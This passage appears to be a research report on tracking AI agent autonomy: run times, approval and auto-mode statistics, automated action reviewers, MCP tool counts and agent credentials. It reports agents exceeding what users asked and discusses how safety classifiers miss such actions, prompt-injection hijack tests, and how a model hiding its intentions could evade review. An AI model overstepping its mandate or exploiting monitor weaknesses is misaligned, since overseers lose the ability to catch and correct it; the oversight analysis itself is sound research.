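In September, OpenAI (2026) also reported that its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, where a workday is eight hours. In November it reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

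The first report's 3.1 is per human workday, but the second report's 5.7 is per calendar day. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 is equivalent to about 8 per workday, so comparing the two figures directly would understate the growth. Most of this is parallel work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

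Two other sets of OpenAI figures are estimates of human effort, though they look like run times. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request for more than eight hours of human work by May. A language model estimated those hours from transcripts. *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report, puts agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours at 23% in March and 46% in October. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

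Agents that succeed on long tasks don't always work alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours needed at least one intervention.

| Figures | What they measure | Repeated over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Length of single turns | Yes, September 2025 to February 2026 |
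| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code | Length of single turns, including waiting | Yes for the 99.9th percentile, March to April 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Actions per prompt | No, one average for October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Johnston and colleagues, Codex | Agent time per user per day, added up | Yes, April to June 2026 |
| Infobae, on OpenAI's researchers | Agent time per researcher per day, added up | Yes, May to October 2026 |

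Single showcase runs don't belong in a table of how long agents run unattended. If a company announces that its agent worked for 30 hours on one program, this shows that a run of that length is possible. But the company chose the example because it was long, and may not say how many attempts failed or how often anyone helped. A tracker could list such records separately, with the date and the amount of help. A trend line through them would mostly show how hard companies were trying to set records.

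The most important gap in the measurements is agents that nobody starts by hand. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists features in Claude Code and Codex that run agents in the background or on a schedule. Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude runs that are part of a batch script. Anthropic says in its June study that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. If users move their longest jobs from an open session to a nightly schedule, the published run times could fall even as agents work alone for longer.

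### What faster models and parallel agents do to the clock

Elapsed time also depends on the model's speed. Shortly before publishing its February study, Anthropic released a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Parallel subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a job, also shorten elapsed time. The table uses an invented job of 300 actions that takes one agent an hour. It assumes that the model's speed determines all of the working time and that the job divides evenly among subagents.

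| How the agent does the job | Elapsed time | Agent time added up, without waiting | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at normal speed | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 300 |
| One agent, 2.5 times as fast | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 300 |
| Four parallel subagents at normal speed | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 300 |
| One agent that also waits two hours for tests | 180 minutes | 60 minutes | 300 |

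The agent does the same work without a person in all four cases, but the elapsed time varies by a factor of twelve. Switching to subagents leaves the user 15 minutes instead of an hour to notice a problem and intervene, yet on a chart of run times it would look like a fall in autonomy.

The number of actions since the last human input is therefore a better main measure. It relates directly to how much can go wrong before anyone looks, especially if the tracker separately counts actions that change something. However, it can undercount changes, because an agent can write a script that makes a thousand of them and run it with one command. The measure also depends on who is using the tool. In Anthropic's June study, a prompt led to about five actions in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, so an influx of newcomers would lower the average, just as it lowers a percentile.

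Elapsed time is still worth recording because it shows how much time a person had available to step in. Total agent time across copies shows how much work is going on, and the peak number of copies helps explain a change in either measure. Osmani also suggests tracking the mean time between interventions and the longest successful unattended run whose work someone accepted. Requiring acceptance excludes agents that are merely stuck. Jellyfish Research found one long run in which an agent only checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

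Each entry should also record whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the run, and whether it ended because the agent finished, asked for help or was interrupted. A tracker could then report scheduled runs separately and detect when work moves to them from interactive sessions.

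## Measuring how much a person still checks

Because run times don't show how closely people check an agent's work, a tracker needs data on what people do when an agent asks for consent, and on whether the agent has to ask at all.

### Approvals and interruptions in early 2026

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before most actions that changed something. Anthropic's February study, cited above for run times, also measured how often users turned on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions.

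Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The curve may also reflect who keeps using the product. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to use auto-approve from the start. Following the same accounts over time would show whether individuals change.

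Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But only some interruptions are checks. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns.

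Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Why the human-involvement figures are an upper bound

For agents that other companies build, Anthropic had only its sample of 998,481 API tool calls. Claude judged that 73% of them had a person in the loop in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. It judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

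Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved. A transcript can contain text written by people who aren't steering the agent, such as the posts read by an agent that moderates a forum.

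At least 27% of calls, about 270,000 in the sample, therefore probably had no person involved, and the 73% figure for calls with a person is probably too high. Anthropic attaches its caveat to the 80% figure, but the 73% is the tighter upper limit on human oversight. That limit covers only involvement that appears in the transcript, and a customer's staff might review the agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see.

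A low share of irreversible calls also gives limited reassurance, because it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. The published totals don't show whether a person approved all of these calls or none. A tracker should report human involvement separately for irreversible calls.

### What people do when an agent asks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement of 7 August, has newer figures, with users approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic concludes that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

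An approval rate shows how much a person still checks only if we know how many of the requests deserved a refusal. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97 of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer, which approves about 99% of the requests it handles, and that isn't a sign of fatigue. The 97% approval rate and the 93% in an earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, don't establish a trend either, since the two may count different prompts.

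Settings are better evidence, because people change them to avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command at all and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. (The wording leaves open whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the second case, about 24% of active users have a rule that broad.)

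The 49.5% figure was growing by roughly 5 points every 5 weeks. Part of that growth is built into the measure, because someone who wrote one rule in March and forgot about it still counts in June. The 62% figure has the same problem, since it counts users who have ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed, which was 25%, is a better indicator of the trend because it reflects what people are doing now and can fall as well as rise.

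### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, and Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

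The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of disagreements, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring consent from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands in this test, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. Adding a person would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

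Anthropic had an interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, it published the experiment to justify a new default, and it says in the same announcement that business customers who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A gap this wide would probably remain even if the design were somewhat biased. But the testers had no stake in the code, and they worked in a disposable environment, where they had less reason to worry about a destructive command than they would on a live system. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the engineering post, it reported blocking 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' traffic.

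A smaller independent experiment gave a very different figure for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, an automated reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the participants. It sent them all seven of the overreaching actions, and they approved 46% of those.

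The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% has several possible causes. Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, and they saw at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. The actions were also milder, such as buying travel insurance for 12 dollars, which some participants may have been happy to have. In a third group, participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending and deleting. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People's catch rate seems to depend a lot on the setting, so a tracker shouldn't apply either number to a different product.

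### How well the automated check works

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a second model, a classifier, to review some actions before they run. In the design the engineering post describes, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and anything outside the project go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

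The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but misjudged the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommended the mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks.

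In August, Anthropic argued that auto mode is also safer than the typical user. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The data come from real use, but Anthropic didn't assign people to the two modes, and a model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, auto mode's share would also be lower if the safety systems flagged its sessions more readily for minor problems, even if it were no safer.

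Tests by outsiders partly fill this gap. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks, so most of that result is due to the models.

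### From asking a person to asking a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a research preview. At the time, every file write and shell command needed the user's approval by default. Within eight months, Anthropic had reversed that default in most places.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
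| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans, including Pro, Max and Team |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By late November | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |

Anthropic's documentation lists some exceptions. Organizations that use its settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, and so do runs that a script starts without a person present. In those runs, an action that needs approval fails unless someone has allowed it beforehand. Users who had already chosen a default keep it, though they may be asked once whether to switch.

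OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, for Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run ordinary commands, and needs approval to go beyond it. With Auto-review on, a separate agent decides on those requests. As of early September, OpenAI still suggested starting with "Ask for approval", which leaves the decision to the user. In the desktop app, users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from the two companies around the beginning of June and found that Claude and Codex both asked the user by default.

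There is less evidence from other companies, though HubSpot's Breeze also required approval by default at the end of 2025.

Default settings are easier to track than actual use, but they can also mislead. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a blog post about an August release, describes a new option that hands approvals to the reviewing agent for a single run without changing the saved configuration. A tracker that read only configuration files would record a person as making the approval decisions in such a run.

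### The break in the series

Before August, Claude Code users who worked with auto-approve had usually turned it on themselves, so its use was an imperfect sign of trust. Once a classifier approves actions by default, a session without manual approval may only mean that the user never opened the settings.

Suppose that users turn on auto-approve in 300 of 1,000 sessions in July. Auto-approve then becomes the default, and in September 900 of 1,000 sessions use it, while users switch back to manual mode in the other 100. The auto-approve rate would rise from 30% to 90%, although possibly no one's trust in the agent changed.

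Some people bypassed the checks only to avoid the prompts, and auto mode gives them another way to do that. If they switch, the share of unchecked sessions will fall. A classifier would then be reviewing actions that nothing reviewed before, but the fall wouldn't mean that people had become more cautious.

Three other series break at the same point:

- The share of users with shell allow-rules will probably level off, since fewer prompts leave people less reason to write them. Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules while it is on.
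- The approval rate for prompts now covers a different set of requests, mostly from people who prefer manual mode and from sessions in which the classifier has blocked several actions.
- The agent's own questions should become rarer, because auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification.

The last change matters most for oversight, because in February Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight in deployed systems.

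A tracker should end the old series on 14 August 2026 for the plans that changed that day, and on the later dates when the other plans changed. The new series should record whether a person, a classifier or nothing approved each action, and whether the user, an administrator or the vendor chose that arrangement. People's attitudes will still show in how often they switch from the default back to manual approval or on to no checks.

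### Whether a classifier's approval counts as supervision

The argument for counting auto mode as oversight starts with how poorly people review commands. If reviewers approve most dangerous commands, their consent is largely a formality, and a check that stops far more of them protects the user better. In February, Anthropic argued that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and it advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action. Auto mode arguably fits that description, because users can still interrupt, change the mode or write rules that block certain actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people also supervise agents by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, neither of which an approval rate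 measures.

The case against automated review is that people learn what the agent did only afterwards, if at all. Michael and Roesner found that automated reviewers offer users little transparency or control. A classifier can also share the agent's weaknesses. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model by default, so something that misleads the agent, or a fault that both models acquired in training, may also get past the check. Trębacz and colleagues don't consider OpenAI's version, Auto-review, a guarantee of security. They warn that a model hiding its intentions could phrase a request to look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

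The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is how often agents delete the wrong files or leak a password, and there the evidence so far favours the classifier, at least over the average user. The other is whether people would notice AI systems moving towards something nobody wants, and replacing a person with another AI model removes one of the points where they could. A tracker meant to detect an approaching decisive opportunity has to address the second question, so it should count a classifier's approval as a safeguard but leave it out of the figures for human supervision.

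### What to record instead

Two measures keep their meaning when the default changes: the share of actions a person saw before they took effect, and the share a person could still have stopped or undone.

The first measure can be calculated from an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI that Trębacz and colleagues give. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

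| | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions put to a person | 720 | 3 |
| Share of all actions | 7.2% | 0.03% |
| Share of actions that needed to leave the sandbox | 100% | 0.4% |

The share of actions a person checks depends heavily on which actions are counted. Even under manual approval, a person saw only about one action in 14, because most happened inside the sandbox. The last row is more useful because it covers the actions most likely to affect anything outside the project. But if OpenAI enlarged the sandbox, fewer actions would need to leave it, and the last row could stay the same while people saw less. The share of all actions that people saw would fall, so a tracker needs both rows.

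The second measure depends on timing. For example, an agent might write one email to a customer every hour from 1 a.m. to 8 a.m., while the mail system holds each message for three hours before sending it. An employee who starts work at 8 a.m. has seen none of the eight emails, but she can still stop the last three. If the company extends the delay to twelve hours, she can stop all eight, even though the agent and its approval setting are the same. An action should count as stoppable only if someone is due to look at it before it becomes final and has the access needed to cancel it.

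Vendors already collect much of the data these measures require. OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how many requests the reviewer rejects and how often users overrule the reviewer. The log would also need to record when each action became final and whether a person had seen it by then. Here too, reading and searching should be counted separately.

People may not read the prompts they are shown. Companies can test this the way Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a prompt's text with a dangerous command that never runs, and reporting the share of these commands that people reject. Repeating the test every few months with similar commands would show whether people who still approve actions by hand are paying more or less attention.

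## Counting the tools agents are connected to

Approval settings determine what happens when an agent tries to act, but the actions it can try, called its action space, depend on its tools. An agent connected to a browser and a payroll system can do more damage than one that only searches documents. Much of the public evidence about the growth of action spaces comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers tools such as "list events" and "create event" to any agent that supports the standard.

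Many developers publish their servers, so outsiders can count them. Stein (2026) did this in *How are AI agents used?* for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The work was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which is interested in agents that make payments.

### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, for projects that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or introductory README file. He added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from two popular lists. The search produced 73,338 candidates.

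Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The next step used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and to extract the tools that each remaining README described. After servers without clearly defined tools were also removed, 19,388 servers remained, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools, or about nine each.

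Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. The time series dates all of a server's tools to the server's creation date. If a server launched with three tools in January 2025 and had 30 by October, the series shows 30 from January, which makes the early counts too high. Servers deleted before they were recorded are missing from the early counts, which makes those counts too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

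### How a model sorted the tools

Sonnet 4.5 also classified each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool, based on its name, description and inputs. Perception tools fetch information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools process information, as a calculator does. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. The categories follow a taxonomy from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The action category is broad enough to include logging in to a website and running code in a sandbox, which may not change anything important.

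The model separately labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server works in a constrained environment, such as one company's booking system, while a general-purpose server gives access to an unrestricted one, such as a web browser or a whole computer. All of a server's tools share its label, so a tool that only reads the title of a web page counts as general-purpose if it belongs to a browser server.

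To check the labels, Stein had people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning classify random samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On the general-purpose versus narrow-purpose labels, agreement was 72% and kappa only 0.3.

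The 72% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model called about 21% of servers general-purpose, so a validator who labelled every server narrow-purpose would have agreed with it about 79% of the time, assuming the sample had the same mix. The prompt may also have pushed the model towards the general-purpose label, because one of its worked examples gives that label to a server with almost no documentation. Trends in action tools therefore deserve more confidence than trends in general-purpose tools.

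### What changed by February 2026

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads, registered companies' servers only | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Published tools, running total | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
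| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |

The rise in action tools mainly reflects a change in what people download. Over the whole period, action tools were 36% of published tools but 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools were 14% of published tools and 45% of downloads. The general-purpose share of published servers hardly changed. Developers kept publishing many read-only tools, while downloads shifted towards servers that let agents operate a browser or a computer.

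Because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, the shift comes entirely from changes in which servers people downloaded. If a popular server that could only read files later gained the ability to delete them, the series wouldn't show it. Servers do change, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents cope when they do.

The nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is also weak evidence about their future share. Stein fitted a curve that levels off at 55% of downloads, but the confidence interval for that ceiling runs from 50% to 100%.

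Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in a US government database, where employees rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. But the rating applies to the occupation, not the action, so a tool that renames a file could get the same score as one that deletes a company's database.

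### Servers that AI helped to build

Stein counted a new server as built with AI help if its first 30 days of development left at least one visible trace, such as a change that names Claude Code as co-author or a settings file for a coding agent. About 69% of these servers had traces of Claude Code.

Stein's method probably undercounts AI help. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged that AI had written most or all of the README in 85, but Stein's method found signs of AI help in only 24 of those. The series may also overstate the rise in AI help, because pasting code from a chatbot leaves no trace and using Claude Code does. If many developers switched from one to the other in 2025, the series would have risen even if the number of servers built with AI help had not.

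A trace also doesn't show that an agent expanded its own access to tools. In most cases, a person presumably asked an agent to write the server and then published it. The figure matters mainly because developers can now produce tools faster.

### The growth rate, and why it measures supply

The number of published tools went from 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026, 13 months later:

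177,000 / 4,888 ≈ 36 times as many tools

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 doublings

13 months / 5.2 ≈ 2.5 months per doubling

Measuring from January 2025 inflates this rate, because MCP was only two months old then and almost anything grows quickly just after launch. The total is also cumulative, so a server that its developer abandoned in March 2025 still counts in February 2026.

Most importantly, the number counts the tools developers have published for agents, not the tools any particular agent has. Stein writes that agents in early 2026 have access to 36 times as many public tools as a year before, but this is true only in the sense that their owners could install those tools. Many servers also do the same job. If an agent can already create calendar events, another calendar server that does the same thing doesn't expand its action space.

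Tracking the supply of tools can still give early warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on 5 December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. A tracker that followed GitHub would have had four to eight months' notice. This is one favourable example, though, and it doesn't show how many other tools ever reached ordinary users.

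Researchers have begun to study how published servers are adopted. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that earlier datasets don't track how adoption by software projects changes over time. *MCP-Eco* (2026) links servers to the projects whose configuration files name them, which comes closer to showing what people have connected. It cautions that a configured connection doesn't establish use, because a project can list a server that its agents never call.

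### What a download shows

Stein estimates trends in use from downloads. The download data cover the 3,854 of 19,388 servers that Stein could match to npm and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python packages.

A download records an installation, which can lead to ten thousand tool calls or none. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server hundreds of times a day, while someone who keeps it on a laptop may download it once a year. The roughly 175-fold growth in monthly downloads over 13 months could therefore partly reflect a growing number of temporary machines. Download counts also exclude cached copies, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

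Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Suppose people install two servers 1,000 times each. One has two tools, both for reading, and the other has 20, of which 14 are action tools. The first server adds 2,000 uses to the count, and the second adds 20,000, including 14,000 uses of action tools.

| How to count 1,000 installations of each server | Uses of action tools | All uses | Action share |
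|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool counts once per installation | 14,000 | 22,000 | 64% |
| Each installation counts once, split evenly among the server's tools | 700 | 2,000 | 35% |

Neither method is right, because nobody knows which tools the agents called. A tracker could publish the results of both, and a trend that appears in both would be more convincing than a trend in just one.

Downloads are concentrated in a few servers. The top 1% of servers on npm (13 servers) account for 79.3% of its downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI account for 42.9%. If a single server supplied 20% of all counted uses through action tools and the model mislabelled those tools as perception, the action share would drop from 65% to 45%. Agreement on 100 random tools does little to rule out such an error, since a random sample is unlikely to include many tools from the most popular servers. Checking those 26 servers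 by hand would take a day or two and would make the trend more reliable than labelling another thousand random tools would.

The data on registered companies' servers are somewhat reassuring. These servers are better known and account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, and their action share rose even more than the overall share. But they overlap with the rest of the data, so they are not an independent test.

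### What the count can't see

Companies write MCP servers for their own databases and never publish them. Agents probably get much of their access to payroll, customer records and internal systems through these private servers, so the public count may miss the most consequential tools. It also leaves out tools built into a product. Claude Code, for example, can edit files and run shell commands without anyone installing an MCP server.

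A list of tools also shows less about what agents do as more people prefer general-purpose browser and computer tools. If an agent books a flight through an airline's own MCP server, a tracker can see that people have installed a flight-booking tool. If the agent books the same flight in a browser, the tracker sees only the browser, which the agent could also have used to read the news or delete an account. Stein suggests tracking "skills" instead, which are published instructions for combining an agent's tools to do a particular job.

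Stein also warns that the method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. An agent with a command line and a password for a company's accounting system could write a short script that changes an invoice, run it once and delete it. The agent would have the same access as if someone had installed an accounting server, but no registry would list the tool. The number of published tools could then level off or fall while agents' action space kept growing, so a tracker should check how often agents write and run code before treating a plateau as good news.

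### Why Cohere's larger count doesn't extend the series

The data in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* end in February 2026. The Institute's public dashboard ends then too, and the Institute doesn't appear to have published a later update. Its summary of the study differs slightly from the paper. For example, the summary gives the initial share of action tools as 24%, while the paper gives 27%. The difference is small next to a rise of about 40 points, but a tracker should note which version a figure comes from.

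*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a newer and larger collection of 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings, gathered in May 2026 from seven public directories. Because this is a separate collection, its count shouldn't simply be added to Stein's series as the next point. Doing so would imply that the number of tools grew by a factor of 3.9 in three months, from 177,436 to 696,291, doubling every month and a half compared with every two and a half months before. On Stein's trend there would have been only about 400,000 tools by May.

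The apparent acceleration could come entirely from the method. Cohere drew on seven directories, while Stein used GitHub, one registry and two lists. Stein's filters, which included requiring at least one star and clearly defined tools, removed almost three quarters of the candidates. Cohere's servers average fewer than six tools each, compared with nine for Stein's, which suggests that the two collections contain different kinds of servers. To combine the two counts, someone would have to apply one set of rules to both collections for the same month, or repeat Stein's search. Cohere has released its dataset, so outsiders could try at least the first.

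The two studies also classify tools differently. Cohere asked whether a tool could carry out a whole work task from the US occupational database, and only 2.6% could. Stein's 36% is the share of tools that change something outside the agent. Both percentages can be right, because a tool that deletes a file changes something without completing a whole work task. Cohere also found that a substantial share of the tools it studied exist only to help agents operate, for instance by registering them or finding other agents. Growth in that group doesn't necessarily give agents more access to the outside world.

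Even the number of servers depends on what counts as one:

| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number of servers |
|---|---|---|
| February | Stein: public servers that passed the filters | 19,388 |
| May | Cohere: listings in seven directories, without duplicates | 123,069 |
| July | Servers that answered on the public internet | about 640 |

The July figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study that describes it as a lower bound. Most MCP servers run on a user's own computer or inside a company's network, where an outside scan can't reach them. A list of servers also goes out of date quickly. In the same study, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed by one scan were missing from the next scan three days later.

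### How often models call tools

Records of actual tool calls avoid some of these problems. The best public series comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models from different developers. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this traffic involved tools. It counts tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, and calls a token "agentic" if it belongs to a response that ended with a tool call.

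| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Share of tokens on responses ending in a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| February 2026 | 47.9 | 44.8% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The January 2025 figure is too low to use as a baseline because tool calls first appear in OpenRouter's data on 18 January. May 2025 would also be a poor baseline because the share more than doubled from April, then fell back to 8.5% in June. A single large customer could cause such a spike on a platform of this size. The rise since October 2025 is much more convincing because the share has gone up every month. Between September 2025 and September 2026, tokens on tool-calling responses grew about 200-fold, while all other tokens grew about sixfold.

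Token counts overstate the number of calls, however, because an agent usually resends the whole history of the job to the model at every step. Suppose a job starts with 10,000 tokens and each tool call adds 2,000. A job with 20 calls uses 580,000 tokens, and one with 40 calls uses 1.96 million, or 3.4 times as many for twice the calls. Longer jobs therefore raise the token share faster than they raise the number of actions.

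Borri and colleagues also report that in a sample from June to October 2026, agent requests used about 48,000 tokens on average and coding requests about 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. If responses that end in a tool call are about as large as agent and coding requests, their 76.8% share of tokens in September would correspond to only about 37% of responses, which is still a large share.

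In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, a parallel study of the same company's data, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that the agentic share of spending rose more slowly than the agentic share of tokens, partly because much of the repeated text comes from a cache, which makes it cheaper. They also caution that OpenRouter probably over-represents developers and other sophisticated users. The platform handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and its trend might not hold for the rest.

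The OpenRouter share doesn't distinguish tools that read from tools that act, so it can't confirm the shift that Stein found. It could still help measure the gap between the tools agents have and the tools they use. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter also records whether a request offered the model any tools, even if the model called none. *State of AI* leaves that figure out because OpenRouter had only begun collecting it in September 2025. There is now more than a year of data. If the share of requests that offer tools rose while the share that call them stayed flat, people would be giving models access that the models don't yet use, and a count of calls alone wouldn't show this.

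## Measuring agents' access to infrastructure and company data

Public tool counts leave out most of what agents can reach inside a company, such as customer records, cloud servers and the pipelines that build and release its software. Measuring that access requires finding out whose permissions each agent uses.

### Whose rights an agent uses

When an agent opens a customer database, the database checks a credential that belongs to an account. That account may be the agent's own, a service account shared by several programs, or the account of the employee who set up the agent. The employee can give the agent one of her keys or click "allow" when a tool requests access to her email or files. Clicking "allow" creates an OAuth grant, which lets one cloud service act on her behalf in another.

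Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that summarizes new orders every Monday. It needs one table of the sales database, but it inherits her access to the whole customer list, including the right to export it. If she stops using the agent, it keeps this access until someone revokes it. Access that remains after the task ends is called standing access.

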